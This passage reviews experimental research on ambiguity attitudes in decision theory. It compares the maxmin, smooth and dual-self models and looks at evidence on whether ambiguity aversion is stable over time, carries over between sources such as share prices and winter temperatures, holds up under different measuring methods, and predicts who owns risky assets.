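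The result is only suggestive. When the researchers applied the same 20-cent tolerance to the definition of neutrality, the averse group shrank to 25 and its preference for the die was no longer significant. The 16 seekers should have disliked the die, but on average they valued it slightly above the single suits.

A follow-up with 86 other students removed the ambiguity by filling the bag, in public view, with equal numbers of the two kinds of ball. The method still classed 20 students as ambiguity-averse and 16 as ambiguity-seeking, so much of what it measures must be error or trouble with combining probabilities. But the extra value of the die with two balls disappeared, as expected if the preference in the main experiment was a response to ambiguity.

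The two tests favour different models because they examine different properties. Alpha-maxmin allows for insensitivity but depends only on the best and worst cases. The smooth model also includes the cases in between, but with a concave φ it implies ambiguity aversion at every likelihood.

### Optimism and pessimism in one person

Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, start from people who are averse in some problems and seeking in others. They model a choice as a game between two forces, Optimism and Pessimism. In the basic version,

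V(f) = max over P in C of [min over p in P of Eₚ[u(f)]],

where C is a collection of sets of priors. Optimism picks one of the sets, and Pessimism then picks the worst prior in it. If C contains only one set, the formula is maxmin. If every set contains just one prior, the person always goes by the best case.

The two bets are easy to fit. For the bag of ten colours, the collection C can contain one set for each colour, made up of all the priors that give that colour at least a 15% chance. Whichever colour the person bets on, Optimism picks that colour's set, and Pessimism can't lower the chance below 15%. The same construction with 43% fits the bag of two colours. C represents both beliefs and attitude, as a capacity does, and here it differs between the two bags.

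The same construction, with one set for every event, can reproduce any matching probabilities, provided that no event has a lower one than an event it contains. For win-or-nothing bets, the model therefore shows how mixed attitudes can be consistent but hardly predicts where they will occur. Subtracting a fixed utility from every outcome changes neither Optimism's choice nor Pessimism's, so a person who is ambiguity-averse for an even-chance gain must still be ambiguity-averse for an even-chance loss.

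### Is average aversion enough?

Hardly any of Cubitt's 97 students were close to the group's average, though an economist who uses maxmin to explain share prices might reply that individual differences don't matter if people are averse on average. The students were averse on average, valuing the known bet €0.45 above the ambiguous one. But half of them were neutral and valued the two bets equally, while the averse students valued the known bet €1.90 more on average and the seekers valued it €0.93 less.

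Differences in attitudes to ambiguity matter when a model's result depends on everyone sharing the same attitude. Suppose investors think a share's average return could be anywhere from −1% to 5%. A maxmin investor, who judges each option by its worst case, neither buys the share, which could lose 1% on average, nor sells it short, which could lose 5%. A neutral investor who expects 2% buys. If half of investors are neutral, a model that applies the maxmin rule to everyone predicts that nobody takes part in the market, when half would.

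The choice of model can matter as much as the average. Cubitt and his co-authors cite Epstein and Schneider, who discuss financial applications that work with maxmin but fail with the smooth model. In the share example, an investor in the smooth model with the same average belief buys at least a little, because φ is practically a straight line over the small range of outcomes that a small enough holding produces. Other work in macroeconomics and finance uses the smooth model because it lets economists set beliefs and attitude separately. Changing the parameter within one model can also reverse a conclusion. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026), a theoretical paper built on alpha-maxmin, the utility function is convex when α is 1 and concave when α is 0.

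Economists can also extend the applied models to include ambiguity seekers. *Measuring ambiguity attitude* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017) does this for multiplier preferences, which macroeconomists use for people who doubt their own model of the economy, and measures the result in Dutch and American samples. But the extended model gives each person a single number, so a person must be either averse or seeking at all likelihoods.

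The average depends on the bet. Non-neutral subjects gave 0.43 for a gain with a 50% chance, which maxmin fits if people trust their beliefs 86%. For a gain with a 10% chance, the same model predicts 0.086, which is aversion, but those subjects gave 0.15. For a loss with a 10% chance, it predicts 0.23. This overstates how much the subjects add to the 10% chance by a factor of about two and a half, and so overstates their demand for insurance. Assuming average aversion is a reasonable shortcut for moderately likely gains, but it gives the wrong sign for unlikely ones.

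## Is ambiguity attitude a stable trait?

An economist who measures someone's ambiguity aversion in a laboratory and then uses it to predict how that person will invest is treating the attitude as a fixed trait. That involves five separate claims:

- People who face the same question twice in one session answer it the same way.
- Their attitude lasts for months or years.
- It carries over from one source of uncertainty to another, such as from share prices to the weather.
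- It doesn't depend on how the experimenter measures it.
- It predicts what they do outside the experiment.

Ambiguity attitude can be stable in one sense but not in another. For example, someone might avoid ambiguous urns all their life but be willing to bet on the weather, in which case their attitude would be stable over time but not across sources of ambiguity.

### The same question four times

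There is already reason to doubt that people repeat their answers, since 36% of the Santa Barbara students who bet with a fixed colour were incoherent or changed category within minutes. *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency* (Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues, 2016) examined this more closely, using the card version of the three-colour problem from the 2012 experiment. Each subject went through the whole titration four times, with new decks and a new colour in place of black. Each round gave one interval for each of the subject's two indifference points, r1 and r2, which placed the subject on one square of an eight-by-eight board.

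The researchers scored inconsistency as the smallest number of steps needed to move all four answers onto one square. A subject who lands on the same square three times and two squares away once scores 2. Of 400 subjects, 9% landed on the same square every time, 29% scored 2 or less, 44% scored 3 to 5, and 28% scored 6 or more. The median was 4, an average of one step per round.

Someone who answered by tossing coins would score between 12 and 13 on average, and only 6% of subjects scored 10 or more. So most people had a position they kept returning to. But near the middle of the board, one step equals four to six percentage points of probability, about as much as a mildly averse subject would give up to avoid ambiguity. The typical variation in a subject's answers is therefore enough to turn a neutral answer into an averse one.

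| Share of answers that fit each attitude | Consistent subjects (score 0–2) | Middling (3–5) | Inconsistent (6 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 45% | 44% | 43% |
| Neutral | 63% | 45% | 34% |
| Seeking | 11% | 22% | 33% |

(The columns add up to more than 100% because two squares near the centre of the board each fit two attitudes.)

Voorhoeve and colleagues conclude that neutral subjects have made up their minds and that ambiguity seeking is a sign of irresolution. Noise could produce most of this pattern. Few consistent subjects are ambiguity seeking, so random errors would add more seeking answers than they remove. Among averse answers, errors probably remove about as many as they add. The bets were all moderately likely, so the conclusion may not extend to ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains. The link between neutrality and consistency isn't settled either. In a 2013 working paper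 by Chew, Ratchford and Sagi, 69% of the subjects who understood the task well were averse, against 48% of those who understood it poorly or weren't paying attention.

The same experiment tested whether attitudes change when the bets are worded differently. In some sessions subjects started with 25 plastic £1 coins and could lose up to 20 of them. The fourfold pattern implies that these subjects should have been less averse than those who bet for gains, but 46% of their answers were averse, compared with 43% for gains. Telling subjects outright that a bet's chance of winning was "anywhere from 33 to 100%" made little difference to aversion.

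This supports stability only at the group level, because each person saw one version. The versions also ran one after another, without random assignment, and had only 80 to 90 subjects each. The neutral share did differ in one comparison, at 52% for gains and 36% for losses when the screens spelled out the ambiguity.

### The same urn two months later

Duersch, Römer and Roth (2013), in *Intertemporal stability of ambiguity preferences*, tested 110 people in Heidelberg in November 2012 and retested 105 of them in January, 47 to 59 days later. Subjects made the two choices of the three-colour problem for urns of 30 balls, and a winning bet paid €4. They counted as averse if they took the known bet both times, as seeking if they took the ambiguous bet both times, and as neutral otherwise.

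A subject might reasonably treat two urns differently, so the experimenters offered the same urn twice. A coin decided which of two urns paid out, and they kept the other for a later round, with time-stamped photographs to show that nobody had touched it. Subjects were no more consistent about the same urn than about a new one of the same kind.

After two months, 57% of the pairs of choices showed the same attitude. Choosing by coin toss would have produced 37.5%, but that benchmark is too low because aversion was common. Averaged over all rounds, about 54% of answers were averse, 37% neutral and 10% seeking. Shuffling those answers at random among the subjects would still leave 44% of pairs matching. The observed 57% is a little under a quarter of the way from 44% to perfect consistency.

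Shorter gaps gave better results. Consistency was 69% to 71% after about ten minutes and 79% for two urns on the same answer sheet. (The published version, Duersch, Römer and Roth (2017), in *Intertemporal stability of uncertainty preferences*, puts the last figure at 75%, and adds that the consistency of attitudes to risk did not change significantly over the two months.)

The 57% match rate after two months could come from a population whose attitudes never changed, because subjects couldn't say they were indifferent. Suppose a third of them were firmly averse and the rest were indifferent and picked at random. The averse third would give matching answers every time and the others 37.5% of the time, for an overall rate of 58%. The answers would be 50% averse, 33% neutral and 17% seeking, which is close to what the experimenters saw. The higher rates at shorter gaps need a further explanation,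 such as indifferent people repeating an arbitrary choice while they still remember it.

Consistency seemed to depend on memory. The experimenters paid subjects €0.25 for each November choice they could recall, and 58% recalled theirs correctly. These subjects were about as consistent after two months as after ten minutes, while the others' choices were hardly more consistent than random ones. But a person with a firm preference can "recall" the old choice by stating the current one, so stable attitudes may cause good recall rather than result from it.

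### Six waves of Dutch adults

With only two sessions, researchers can't tell a change of attitude from a mistake. von Gaudecker and colleagues ran six, half a year apart, from November 2018 to May 2021. Their 2,177 subjects were the people who handle the money in a representative sample of Dutch households. In each wave, subjects chose between known chances of winning €20 and bets on seven events about how €1,000 invested in the Amsterdam stock index would do over the next six months. Three of the events together covered all the possibilities, and three others were their complements.

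| Event | How often it happened, 1999–2019 | Subjects' own estimate of that | Average matching probability of the event | Average matching probability of its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of more than 10% | 24% | 31% | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Loss of more than 5% | 28% | 22% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Anything in between | 48% | 47% | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The single events average 0.427 and the opposites 0.50, so the indexes of aversion and insensitivity are

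b = 1 − 0.50 − 0.427 = 0.07

a = 3 × (0.333 − (0.50 − 0.427)) = 0.78.

These values give the straight line m(p) = 0.35 + 0.22p for the matching probability. For an event the average respondent considered 50% likely, the matching probability was about four percentage points lower, which is mild ambiguity aversion. The average respondent was also very insensitive to likelihood, with a matching probability that rose by only about two points when an event became ten points likelier, and was ambiguity seeking for events below about 45%.

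Taken at face value, these numbers also imply strange beliefs. For a line this flat to produce the averages in the table, subjects would have had to put the chances of the three events at about 14%, 5% and 82%, but they remembered them as 31%, 22% and 47%. Some of the flatness must be error, because picking at random pulls a person's answers towards the middle whatever the event, which looks exactly like insensitivity.

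The researchers therefore fitted a model in which each matching probability is the value on a person's line plus a random error. The line can't slope downwards, so when people value the less likely of two bets more highly, as 55% did at least once in any given wave, the model counts that as error. It produces three numbers for each person in each wave: b, a and the typical size of the error. (The paper reports half of b, and the figures here double it.)

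Average aversion stayed at 0.07, but average insensitivity fell from 0.78 to 0.58. With that slope, the same table implies beliefs of roughly 23%, 18% and 59%, which are much more reasonable. So the insensitivity is real, but relying on the indexes alone would overstate it by a third.

### How noisy answers and a stable attitude fit together

von Gaudecker and colleagues used each person's estimates from the first three waves to predict those from the last three. The correlation was 0.25 for aversion, 0.36 for insensitivity and 0.32 for the size of the error. These are poor figures if the aim is to describe an individual, though no worse than those for risk. A survey by Chuang and Schechter found correlations of 0.13 to 0.48 between repeated measurements of attitudes to risk in large studies.

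They then corrected for measurement error. Suppose that a measurement is the person's true attitude plus an error unrelated to the errors in other waves. Any two waves then have only the true attitude in common. The researchers can check whether it fades by comparing waves that are far apart with waves that are close together:

corrected coefficient = cov(wave 5, wave 1) / cov(wave 2, wave 1).

If attitudes are stable, the numerator and denominator both equal the variance of the true attitude, so the ratio is 1. If they drift, attitudes in wave 5 have less in common with those in wave 1 than attitudes in wave 2 do, and the ratio falls. The coefficients estimated from all possible combinations of waves were 0.95 for aversion, 0.97 for insensitivity and 0.99 for the error. None differed significantly from 1, although the estimate for aversion is imprecise enough that the true value could be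 about 0.8.

A single measurement can be mostly noise even when the underlying attitude hardly changes. Averaging over several waves reduces this noise. If the errors are independent and single waves have a correlation of r, two averages of n waves each have a correlation of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Waves in each average | Aversion (b) | Insensitivity (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
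| 6 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Even six waves, or about 150 choices, would give only a fair idea of one person's aversion, so the 0.95 should not reassure anyone who plans to measure people once. It is evidence that the lasting part of a person's aversion is stable over time, but that part could still be small.

The "error" also includes real attitudes that don't last. If someone felt cautious one day and really did dislike ambiguity that day, the correction would count that dislike as noise because it was gone by the next wave. There is a hint of this in the Dutch data. In November 2019 the subjects also bet on the coming winter's temperature. Their aversion towards the stock index accounted for 39% of the variation in their aversion towards the temperature in the same sitting, but aversion towards the index in one wave accounted for only 7% of the variation in aversion towards the same index in a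 later wave. Something temporary, whether a mood or a habit of favouring the known chance, affected both sets of answers that day. Insensitivity did not show this pattern, as the corresponding figures were 13% and 14%.

The correction can also overstate stability, because anyone who misunderstood the task in the same way every six months would appear to have a very stable attitude.

### From share prices to winter temperatures

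The temperature bets had the same form as the bets on shares. One event, for example, was a winter at least one degree warmer than the average of the previous five. Von Gaudecker and colleagues estimated how far a person's parameters for the share index carried over to the weather, using the other waves to remove measurement errors, including those specific to the day. The coefficient for aversion was 1.04, which means that it carried over completely. The coefficient was 0.83 for the size of the error and 0.60 for insensitivity.

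The gap fits the view of Baillon and his co-authors that b reflects liking and a reflects understanding, since a person can dislike unknown odds equally everywhere and still understand one subject better than another. It also fits Henkel's weather bets, in which a longer wait raised a and left b almost unchanged. The Dutch researchers cite a similar study of investors by Anantanasuwong and co-authors, in which a single underlying trait described aversion across several financial sources. But insensitivity towards one source was only weakly related to insensitivity towards another, with a correlation of 0.16 in the full sample and 0.45 without people who made ordering errors.

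They also point to *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored*, a 2018 laboratory study of different domains by Zhihua Li, Julia Müller, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang. They chose their straight-line model partly because it had performed well in that study.

Only two sources were compared, though, and they had a lot in common. The screens, the prize and the wheel of fortune for the known chances were the same for both, and few of the respondents can have been experts on either subject. Heath and Tversky's experts on football or politics ranked bets on their strong subject above known chances and bets on their weak subject slightly below. Aversion may carry over between subjects that a person knows about equally well, but not between a strong subject and a weak one.

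### The same urns in thirty countries

The least encouraging evidence for a stable trait comes from *Off the Charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018), an experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries. Students stated the sure amount they valued as much as each bet on an urn with balls numbered 1 to 8. They did the same for identical bets on an urn in which some numbers might be missing and others repeated. The ambiguity premium is the gap between the two amounts as a share of the €20 prize.

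At the group level, the results look orderly. The average student was ambiguity averse for gains in every country. For losses, the aversion was much weaker, and in a few countries it was indistinguishable from neutrality. Both averages shifted toward ambiguity seeking as insensitivity predicts, although there was no clear seeking for unlikely gains.

An individual's ambiguity attitude varies a lot from one bet to another. About 84% of the variation in ambiguity premiums for gains was between different bets by the same person, and about 16% was between people. The correlation between any two premiums from the same student was 0.15 to 0.18, compared with 0.38 to 0.40 for risk attitudes in the same experiment. Sex, age, grades, subject of study and answers to a cultural values questionnaire together explained about 3% of the differences between people.

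That last figure is weak evidence about stability, because a lasting trait such as left-handedness can also be impossible to predict from a student's grades. A better test is whether a student gave similar answers to two nearly identical bets, and here too the results were poor. In one pair, the losing outcome was €0 in the first bet and €5 in the second. The correlation between the premiums for the two bets was 0.24 when the chance of winning €20 was 1/8, and 0.53 when it was 7/8. l'Haridon and colleagues think that noise is a substantial part of the explanation.

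Their method probably made it worse. A premium is the difference between two prices, each with its own error. Subtracting one from the other removes what they have in common, including the person's attitude to risk, and keeps both errors. If r is the correlation between two measurements of the same price and c is the correlation between the known and the unknown price, the reliability of the difference is

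(r − c) / (1 − c).

With r at 0.69, the value for the known urn in the likelier pair, and c at one third, the result is 0.54, almost exactly what they observed. The students' prices were fairly consistent, but the differences between prices were less so. Averaging the premiums makes them more consistent. If single premiums correlate at 0.16, averages of six correlate at about 0.53.

### One attitude under several methods

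Of the five claims, the claim that ambiguity attitude is independent of the measuring method has the weakest support. When Trautmann and his co-authors asked the same people to choose between two urns and to price them, nearly half of those who had chosen the unknown urn offered more for the known one. Results differ almost as much between versions of Ellsberg's own problem. Voorhoeve and colleagues cite a count by Chew and co-authors in which an average of 66% of responses were ambiguity-averse in ten studies of the two-colour problem, and 27% in seven studies of the three-colour problem. Those studies used different people in different laboratories, but Stahl compared the two problems directly and also found more aversion with two colours (70% against 55%).

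How stable ambiguity attitudes appear also depends on how the indexes are calculated. When von Gaudecker and colleagues calculated them from the same answers without modelling the errors, the correlation between early and late measurements of insensitivity dropped from 0.36 to 0.17. In a quarter of cases, the insensitivity index a was above 1, which implies more insensitivity than that of someone who values every event alike. One person in five was classified as a different type.

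It is less clear whether any method is much better than the others. L'Haridon and colleagues compared their prices with the matching probabilities that Dimmock's team collected in the United States. The likelihood of the event explained 43% of the variation within a person in the American data and at most 19% in their own, so matching probabilities seem less noisy. But 42% of the Americans' answers to check questions were inconsistent, compared with 24% to 28% for comparable checks in the 30 countries l'Haridon's team studied.

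Different methods might still rank people in the same order of ambiguity aversion, even if they give different estimates of how many people are averse. The Dutch panel can't test this, because everybody answered in the same format in all six waves.

### What the attitudes predict

Researchers have often failed to connect measured ambiguity attitudes with behaviour. In a large field experiment on rainfall insurance in India, Giné, Townsend and Vickery found no relation between ambiguity aversion and buying a policy. Sutter and co-authors found only a weak relation between ambiguity attitudes and adolescents' behaviour. Muthukrishnan, Wathieu and Xu (2009) did find a link in their study of why people prefer established brands.

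Noise alone could account for many of these failures. Suppose people's true aversion has a correlation of 0.30 with whether they buy insurance, and the experimenter measures it once, with the reliability of a single Dutch wave (0.25). The observed correlation would be 0.30 × √0.25, or 0.15. The experimenter would need about 350 people to detect that reliably, compared with 85 if the measure were perfect.

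Von Gaudecker's team had the advantage of six waves, which they pooled into one set of estimates per person. An algorithm then sorted people into the four types by these estimates:

| Type | Share | b | a | Error | Takes the ambiguous bet at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neutral | 30% | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 70% | 50% | 31% |
| Averse | 27% | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 58% | 15% | 1% |
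| Seeking | 23% | −0.11 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 93% | 64% | 24% |
| High noise | 20% | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 60% | 45% | 30% |

The last three columns give the probability that a typical member of each type prefers an ambiguous event to a known chance they consider equally likely. Even the averse type usually takes the ambiguous bet at 25%, because insensitivity outweighs aversion there.

The seekers' errors are only slightly larger than those of the averse and near-neutral groups. This is evidence against the idea that ambiguity seeking is mere indecision, at least for bets on a stock index. But the boundaries between the types are somewhat arbitrary, because people are spread continuously over the possible values. With three groups instead of four, the algorithm assigns the seekers to the other groups, and the near-neutral group grows to almost 40%.

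About 20% of the sample owned shares, funds or other risky assets. Compared with the near neutral, the averse were 23 percentage points less likely to own them, the high-noise group 18 points less likely and the seekers 10 points less likely. But the near neutral were also richer, better educated and much better with numbers. After the researchers controlled for these differences, along with age, sex, income and risk aversion, the gaps shrank to 8, 5 and 2 points. The researchers reached similar conclusions using administrative records of people's assets.

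An 8-point gap is large when only one person in five owns such assets, and larger than the 1.6 points per standard deviation that Dimmock and colleagues found in the United States. Whether aversion causes the gap is less clear. The averse didn't differ significantly from the high-noise group after controls, so part of the gap may reflect difficulty with the questions, or with finance generally. Comparing the averse with the seekers isolates aversion better, because the two types have similar insensitivity, errors and schooling, and differ mainly in b. The averse were still almost 7 points less likely than the seekers to own risky assets, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

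Causation could also run the other way. The bets were on the stock index, which shareholders have a reason to follow, so owning shares may make those bets feel less ambiguous. This is a serious worry for insensitivity, which carried over only partly to the temperature bets. It is a smaller worry for aversion, because owning shares doesn't teach people about the weather, and people averse to betting on the index were just as averse to betting on temperature.
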